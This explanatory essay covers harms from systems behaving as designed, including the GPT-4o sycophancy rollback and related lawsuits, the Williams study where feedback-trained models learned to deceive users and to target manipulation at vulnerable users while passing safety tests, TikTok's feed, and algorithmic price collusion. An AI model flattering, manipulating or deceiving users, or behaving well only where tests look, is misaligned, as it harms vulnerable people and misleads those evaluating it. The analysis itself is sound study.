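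About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

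### How users' ratings entered the training

OpenAI trains each update in two stages. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, and several reward signals score them. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

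The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The new signal was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or the effect of each change.

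OpenAI often tests such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial by itself. Separate tests can miss a combined effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.30 points above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.12 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.18 with any one change and by 0.06 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training begins to favour it.

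### What the checks measured

OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it. The table sets out the main checks.

| Check | What it could reveal | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | How well the model handles mathematics, coding and chat, and some aspects of its personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Whether malicious users can do direct harm with the model, and how it answers questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
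| Trial with a small number of users | Whether people like the new version | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model feels helpful and respectful in use | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

None of these checks measured flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process covered none of this. The company also had not asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about a change in tone and style.

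The user trial was also weak because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, while the training had rewarded the model for good ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers help anyone. The developers of the hospital score had a similar problem when they tested a model that predicted costs by comparing its predictions with actual costs.

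The update had good test results, but a few testers had a vague sense that something was wrong. OpenAI released it, and later called this "the wrong call". The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI reduced much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

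### The control structure

In an STPA diagram of this case, OpenAI is at the top. It chooses the reward signals and their weights, and decides when to release a model. The reward signals change the model during training, the model answers users, and some users rate the answers. These ratings feed back up the diagram, both as a reward in training and as evidence for OpenAI's staff of how good the model is. Users therefore help to control the model, although each of them is only judging an answer.

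The diagram has no strong channel for information about what happens to people later, such as whether a decision that ChatGPT praised turned out badly. In its first account, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its process model equated users' approval with their interests, and more ratings of the same kind could not correct that error.

One unsafe control action is of the "given" type:

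*The rating signal rewards an answer that pleases a user by encouraging a harmful belief or plan.*

Another, at the company level, is OpenAI releasing an update that does this. Reversing it gives a constraint testers can use: before releasing an update, OpenAI must measure how the model responds to users who are mistaken or at risk.

Another copy of GPT-4o trained with the same data and signals would probably have flattered people too, so the case passes the replacement test as it applies to training. But the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so GPT-4o broke a good requirement that no release test covered. This differs from the English reactor case, where the program did what was required and the requirement itself was at fault.

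### Experiments with simulated ratings

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't isolate the effect of user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied that effect some months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, using about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of setting.

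| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a wish to do something harmful | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | Persuading the user to try it, because the simulated experience was pleasant | Leave out the negative consequences |
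| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly with even extreme views |

The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except some in which users asked for advice. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. A different training method gave similar results in preliminary tests.

In another experiment, the researchers made only some of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encourage only them. Training favours this because it earns more approval than treating everyone the same way. If the vulnerable 2% approved only of encouragement and everyone else approved only of caution, a model that always urged caution would please 98% of users, while one that gave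 each group the response it preferred would please everyone.

Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves properly with most people. The manipulative models often scored little or no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data during training did little to reduce the manipulation but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

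These experiments show that a model can learn from ratings to manipulate people if some people reward it for doing so. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves and concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They also made vulnerable users easy to spot by including descriptions that implied these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Ratings were the only reward in the experiments, whereas OpenAI used them as one of several signals.

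### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release. This would apply even when the evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and user trials looked good. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try updates early, publish each update's known limitations, and weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily in training.

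OpenAI made at least one change in a later model, GPT-5. Its report on that model describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy, according to the reference list of *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 language models.

The clearest evidence that the new release process works would be an update OpenAI held back because of it, or a series of releases that independent testers found less sycophantic. The available measurements are closer to the second, but their results are mixed.

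### How common flattery is now

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Another model counted the considerations in each first reply that supported or opposed the user. Every tested model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones, and newer models leaned towards the user about as much as older ones. Some of this lean may be justified, because some of what people propose is sensible.

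The study also found that 73.5% of these models were less sycophantic than a baseline that averaged GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. This reflects poorly on OpenAI, but the baseline combines a model from before the promised changes with one from after them, so it can't show whether the changes helped.

Other tests find much less sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used an older style of test and found sycophancy in 0% to 6.7% of cases for three small or mid-sized models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers concluded that the test had become too easy for recent models. They then used ELEPHANT, which tests for subtler habits such as validating users' feelings or accepting their view of a problem without question. On open-ended questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning step by step in the usual way, validated the user in 80% of replies, compared with 30% for people. This sample had only ten prompts,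 so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the two tests clearly measure different things.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) examined 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models and found a low average level of sycophancy. More sycophantic responses tended to score worse for truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.40. But one model gave both scores at once, so the link may partly reflect how that model scores responses.

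How researchers access a model can also affect their results. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares chat interfaces with the programming interfaces, or APIs, that developers use, based on 1,000 posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* queried its 102 models through APIs, so its results may not match what people see in a chat window.

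### Lawsuits over harm to users

In its two accounts of the April update, OpenAI acknowledged that the update was sycophantic and that the company released it despite some testers' doubts. Neither account reports that the update injured anyone. Claims of injury come from lawsuits, most of which concern ChatGPT's design more broadly.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them. Seven more suits followed in November. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". Five of these first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48,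 according to a plaintiffs' motion summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had withdrawn the April update more than three months earlier, so that version alone is unlikely to account for the deaths.

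Chat records can show what ChatGPT wrote to someone, but it is much harder to establish what that person would have done after a different reply, especially if they were already ill. Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product with a defective design. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says the plaintiffs are applying familiar legal doctrines to a novel situation. The plaintiffs in the Raine case, for example, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

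As part of its defence in a separate case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported. These arguments concern harm to third parties, so they don't fully address the claims of users' families.

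In February 2026, a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that a federal judge has also let a suit over the Soelberg killing proceed alongside the state one. That ruling addressed whether the two suits overlapped and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible.

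The number of cases is still growing. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states treat sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the sycophancy of April 2025 as an unintended side effect that it failed to measure. Four people or families also filed private suits on 14 October, including the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who had died. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

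## Video feeds that recommend more of what people watch

ChatGPT's users knew they were rating an answer when they pressed the thumbs-up button, but video feeds learn mostly from behaviour that few people think of as a rating, such as how long they watch a video before scrolling on. This often works well, because people tend to watch what they enjoy. However, someone who lingers on videos about weight loss or loneliness may soon see little else.

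In November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces EU rules for the largest online platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok had not done enough to assess or reduce this risk. The Commission objects to what the feed does when it works properly and does not claim that it malfunctioned.

### How an engagement-based feed works

An engagement-based feed chooses what to show by predicting how the viewer will respond. A large platform has too many videos to evaluate them all for each viewer, so the system first selects a smaller set. Machine learning models then estimate how likely the viewer is to finish, like or comment on each video in that set.

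In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The paper also cites a December 2021 report that TikTok ranked videos by similar predictions, namely the expected viewing time and the chances of a like or a comment.

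The system then combines the predictions into a score, for example

score = *w*₁ × P(watches to the end) + *w*₂ × P(likes the video) + …

The developers choose the weights. Suppose a viewer has a 60% chance of finishing a dieting video and a 2% chance of liking it, while the chances for a cookery video are 40% and 8%. With weights of 1 for finishing and 2 for liking, the dieting video scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.56. If the developers raise the weight for liking to 5, the cookery video scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.70.

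The feed shows the highest-scoring videos, records what the viewer does, and uses those records to make its next predictions. The system partly creates the data it learns from, because it can only record how the viewer responds to videos it has shown.

As with the hospital score, the predictions can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what people want to see. Watch time is only a proxy for that, because people also watch things that upset them.

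### A toy feedback loop

The following example does not describe TikTok's algorithm. Suppose 10% of the videos in someone's feed are about dieting. The person watches each of these for 30 seconds on average and each of the other videos for 20 seconds. In each round, the feed gives every topic a share of videos equal to its share of watching time in the previous round.

The odds of a dieting video, meaning its share divided by the share of everything else, then grow by a factor of 30/20, or 1.5, per round. After *n* rounds, the share *p* satisfies

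*pₙ*/(1 − *pₙ*) = 1.5ⁿ × *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀).

| Round | Dieting videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Start | 10% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 8 | 74% |
| 10 | 86.5% |

The person's interest in dieting doesn't change. From the first round to the last, they watch dieting videos ten seconds longer than other videos, and that small difference is enough for the system to fill most of their feed with dieting videos.

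A single correction wouldn't last either. If the person taps a "not interested" button after round 8 and this halves the odds of a dieting video, the share of dieting videos drops from 74% to 59%. Two rounds later it is back at 76%, because the person still watches the remaining dieting videos longer than other videos.

In real feeds, viewers get bored and developers deliberately mix in other topics. If boredom cut the average time on dieting videos below 20 seconds, their share would shrink. The same arithmetic applies to a person who discovers woodworking and is glad to see more of it, so a narrow feed is not harmful in itself.

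### What the Commission found

TikTok's main feed, For You, is a continuous stream of personalised videos. The more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and considers it potentially harmful, especially to minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image.

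Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reported that officials told journalists investigators had deliberately chosen videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. The officials cited trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". The alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds or thousands of these videos in a row, which makes it, in Leveson's terms, an emergent property of the feed. A moderator who checked the videos one at a time could therefore correctly approve them all.

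TikTok already had safeguards, but the Commission considers them ineffective. "Dispersion" techniques, meant to vary the feed, don't sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appear, and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The "not interested" button may not change the feed enough because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the Commission's press release at length.

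The Commission wants TikTok to change the feed's design. It suggests that TikTok rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as an indicator, make user controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would mean setting *w*₁ to zero in the scoring formula above, and the cookery video would then rank first.

TikTok rejects the findings. *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes TikTok's statement that the Commission's claims are "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresent how the platform is built. The company says it gives users direct control over what they see.

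In a post on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described its finding of a breach by TikTok as preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

### The earlier findings against TikTok

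The November case was the Commission's third set of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first, in February, concerned features that encourage people to keep using the app, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. The Commission also criticised TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok's screen time tools seemed ineffective because users could easily dismiss them. The Commission proposed disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). A TikTok spokesperson called this depiction of the platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

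The July findings were about privacy more than repetition. Minors could make their accounts public, and the For You feed could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission asked TikTok to limit such videos by default to people the minor has accepted. TikTok replied that teenagers' accounts already had more than 50 privacy and safety features, according to Tar's *TikTok faces EU preliminary findings over minors' account settings* (2026).

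The November finding was the fifth of its kind against the company, counting cases from 2025. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains that TikTok has so far escaped far-reaching consequences and argues that the Commission could already intervene.

### The duty to look for risks in a working system

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026). Two of these duties are central to the TikTok case.

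Article 34 requires such companies to identify, analyse and assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The text in Prighter's *Article 34* covers risks from the "design or functioning" of a service and from how people use it. The risks include serious harm to mental well-being, and companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute. The duty doesn't depend on a malfunction, so it resembles a safety engineer's hazard analysis.

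Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Prighter's *Article 35* lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the possible measures. Companies must also consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledged that its recommendations could narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching some permitted videos could affect their well-being. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok assessed this risk. TikTok included it in a broad category with dangerous challenges and extended use, and rated the category's overall risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

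The evidence for that lower rating included the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that removals can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by what happened to their feeds afterwards. A more useful test would follow an account used to watch several videos on one theme and count how many more on that theme the feed recommends.

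### The unsafe control action

In an STPA diagram of the feed, the recommender is a controller that chooses each video, and the viewer's behaviour is its feedback. Its process model counts watching a video as wanting it. As with ChatGPT's flattering update, the recommender gets little feedback about how people are doing after they put the phone down.

The unsafe control action is of the "applied too long" type:

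*The feed keeps recommending videos on a theme after repeated exposure has begun to harm the viewer.*

Repetition can cause harm even when no single recommendation is unsafe. The feed must therefore stop repeating a theme before it becomes harmful, but that point probably differs from person to person, and watching time doesn't reveal it. Engineers could instead limit how often the feed repeats sensitive themes and test whether it stays within that limit. TikTok's report describes no such limit. According to Isola, TikTok says in the report only that it adjusts its tolerance for risk based on the latest information.

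The ranking passes the replacement test, because a new model trained to predict the same behaviour would also recommend more of what held people's attention. The dispersion system is harder to classify. It failed if it allowed more repetition than its developers specified, but it functioned as built if they set the limit too high. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing the limit.

### Effects on what people see

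Someone who sees a lot of angry posts may have chosen to follow angry people. Later research on YouTube raised a similar doubt about whether recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme videos. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through recommendations.

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 to separate the effect of ranking from that of people's choice of accounts. For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order. The table gives the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD).

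| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or other out-groups | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
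| Reader's wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 SD |

The hostility measure also counts attacks on the reader's own side. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, an increase of 0.47 SD would place the average tweet in the ranked feed above about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed. Differences of 0.2 SD are small for a single tweet, but people see many tweets.

The last two rows are the most relevant to the proxy. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But readers only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. They also felt somewhat sadder and more anxious with the ranked feed, but also somewhat happier.

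The researchers then reordered each person's tweets by how much the person wanted to see them, which resembles the Commission's proposal to rely on explicit preferences. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. But attacks on opponents remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might get a different result.

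The audit is good evidence that engagement ranking changed what these users saw. It covers one moment on one mainly text-based platform, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It can't show how large the effect is on TikTok.

### Effects on attitudes

Changing what people see doesn't necessarily change what they think. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess and colleagues compared the usual ranked feeds with chronological ones and, according to Milli and colleagues, found no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents when measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

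In another experiment, researchers cut the amount of content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw less uncivil language and more content from sources on the other side. But *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including polarization and belief in false claims. The large sample made these estimates precise, so the change is unlikely to have had a large effect during the experiment.

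Both experiments changed the feeds of people who had already used the platforms for some time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether switching a feed's ranking algorithm on has a different effect from switching it off. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of each switch.

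Switching on X's feed algorithm made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, according to *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

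The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, attributes this difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led them to follow new accounts, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off, so a chronological feed would still contain some of the algorithm's earlier influence. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that the 2020 experiments could not rule out an effect from earlier exposure, which makes them weaker evidence that ranking has no effect. The X experiment found a shift in people's opinions on current issues but not in which party they identified with.

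*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) summarises an experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the platforms' help. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up the feed increased hostility towards political opponents, and moving them down reduced it.

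*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit to compare five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. Three of its ten main outcomes showed statistically significant effects: polarization, positive user experiences and active time on the platforms. The researchers concluded that a different ranking could reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement.

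Together, these experiments suggest that ranking can shift some political attitudes by a few percentage points over several weeks, but that removing it does not quickly reverse the shift. None of them would detect a slower effect. If a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and an experiment's control group would see those posts too.

### Effects on mental health

These experiments offer much less evidence about mental health, which is the Commission's concern. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* measured mental health and found no statistically significant effect. But four of its five rankings were designed to reduce polarization, and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The study did not test whether limiting repeated videos about weight loss or sadness helps vulnerable teenagers.

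According to Martin, the Commission's investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The investigators kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them, and said they had not needed access to the algorithm. Such an analysis can establish that a feed becomes repetitive, but to show that the repetition made people ill, researchers would need to compare similar people whose feeds differ.

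TikTok may have data of this kind. Chase Nasca was 16 when he died by suicide in February 2022. Martin reports that he had been watching one TikTok video after another about sadness and suicide, and that US senators questioned the company about his death in August 2026. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

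Comparing this group with other users could show how much the changes affected people's feeds, and possibly their well-being. One death cannot show this, because nobody knows what he would have seen or done with the changes in place. The review shows that TikTok knew enough about the hazard by then to be testing a remedy.

Articles 34 and 35 require companies to assess foreseeable harm and reduce it. The Commission can therefore win its case without proving that the feed injured a particular person, and with weaker causal evidence than an injured user would need in court.

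### Dangerous though made as designed

Product liability law has long had a category for harm from products that work as built. American courts call it a design defect when the design itself makes every unit unreasonably dangerous, for example if every bottle of a model shatters when someone opens it normally. They distinguish this from a manufacturing defect, in which one unit departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a hairline crack.

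This closely matches the replacement test. Replacing the cracked bottle with a faultless copy would remove the danger, but the badly designed bottle would shatter even if it were made faultlessly.

Courts mainly use two tests for design defects. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as the Raine family argues about ChatGPT. Under the other, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and usually consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. A plaintiff suing over a video feed could propose a feed that ignores viewing time or limits repetition. The company could answer that people would enjoy the alternative less, or that the plaintiff would have been ill anyway.

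American plaintiffs face further obstacles. Courts disagree about whether an online service is a "product". Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment protects some editorial choices. Plaintiffs therefore try to base their claims on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay instead of particular videos. Claims about a recommender are difficult because choosing which videos to show resembles an editor's work.

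### The American trials of 2026

The first jury trial over these claims began in Los Angeles early in 2026. A young woman alleged that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her mental health when she was a child. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. In March, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million in total.

The judge had earlier rejected the product liability claims but allowed claims of negligence, which concern how carefully a company behaved, so the verdict was not a finding of design defect in the strict sense. In the same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law in a case about children's safety. Neither verdict binds the judges in the many other cases that families, school districts and states have brought, and both can be appealed.

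TikTok has also settled a case in Alabama. According to Martin, Commission officials told journalists that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, people disputed whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

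Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. Damage now includes medically recognised harm to psychological health.

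The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence if a claim is plausible, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules could matter a great deal for a personalised feed, because the company holds most of the records of what it recommended and why.

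Courts have yet to decide how far these rules apply to recommendations. The directive counts software as a product but does not count information as one, so a claim about a video's content would probably fail, while a claim about the program that repeatedly recommended it might succeed. An app already on the market before the deadline generally stays under the older rules, but a substantial modification can bring it under the new ones.

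## Pricing and trading algorithms that do harm together

TikTok controls the whole design of its feed, so a regulator can ask one company to change it. When several companies run programs that react to one another, no single company designs the result. Each program can achieve its owner's goal while the programs together overcharge customers or crash a market.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

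Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products and leave their pricing to simple learning programs. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells

*q*₁ = e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

and earns (*p*₁ − 1) × *q*₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither product. The table gives the profits that follow from this formula in three situations.

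| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A cuts its price to 1.66 and B stays at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more in that round by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, each firm could earn more by undercutting the other, but the firms meet again in the next round. A firm that undercuts gains less than 0.08 once and loses more than 0.11 in every later round in which both charge the competitive price. If each firm expects the other to respond to undercutting by charging the competitive price, both may keep their prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

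The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it could face 225 situations. For every price in every situation, it stored an estimate of the profit that would follow, and after each round it updated one of these 3,375 estimates:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

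In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ, which sets how much future profit counts, was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually switched to whatever had worked best. They started with no information about the market, were not instructed to collude, and could not communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as the share of the possible collusive gain:

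Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Across a wide range of settings, Δ was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% with two firms in the main experiment, and 64% with three firms and 56% with four in further simulations. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave much less weight to future profits, Δ fell to 16%.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program responded by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profits. The researchers interpreted this pattern as punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

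### A dispute over the punishment

Later work supports the finding of high prices but casts doubt on this explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched learning off, and found the same drop and recovery after a price cut. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other also responded with a cut in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same point or cycle from all 225 situations, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

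The programs were also vulnerable to a rival that planned ahead. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the original study, but a program that planned its best sequence of prices against its partner could have increased its profit by 17.5% on average. The programs did not find such sequences because they had stopped trying new prices.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices below that level, which the researchers thought was hard to explain as prices simply returning to their usual level. The dispute matters legally because the law may treat a threat of retaliation differently from a habit, but customers pay the same high price either way.

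### Long training and matched programs

The simulations may have little bearing on real shops if programs need years of practice to collude. With settings in the middle of the range, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at one round every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise long before then, and that firms can train programs in simulations before using them.

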